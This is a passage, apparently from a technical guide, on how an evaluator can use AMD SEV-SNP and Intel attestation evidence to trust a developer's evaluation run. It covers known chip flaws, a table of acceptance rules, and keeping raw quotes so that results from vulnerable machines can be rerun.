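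Known flaws can affect the measurements. AMD (2026) disclosed vulnerabilities in its security processor and SEV-SNP, including one that could let an attacker with administrator rights on the host run their own code on protected parts of the chip. An attacker who controlled the security processor could presumably falsify the launch measurement. Tom's Hardware also reported research in which a malicious host could forge AMD attestation reports without physical access. Keeping the server in a guarded building does not prevent software attacks by a developer who administers the host.

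Rejecting every platform that isn't fully up to date may be impractical just after a new advisory, because AMD delivers its fixes through server manufacturers' firmware updates, and a developer who rents a machine has to wait for the provider to install them. The evaluator could allow a short grace period, but only for flaws that don't affect attestation.

The evaluator and developer should agree on the rules before the run:

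| Evidence | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| CPU status | Reject "OutOfDate" unless the agreement lists every advisory as acceptable |
| Flaws that allow false quotes or measurements | Reject until the platform has the fix |
| Debugging | Reject any VM that allows it |
| Verifier's policy | Require the agreed policy by name |
| Owner of the machine | Require a current endorsement from an agreed operator |
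| Missing or empty values | Reject |

Tokens from Intel's Trust Authority list which policies the evidence matched and which it didn't, but the list of matches appears only if someone specified a policy. A validly signed token without that list therefore doesn't show that the platform met the evaluator's rules.

Researchers may also discover a flaw after the evaluator has accepted a score. The evaluator should keep the raw quotes and record the platform's firmware level with the result, so that it can later identify scores from vulnerable machines and ask for those evaluations to be rerun.
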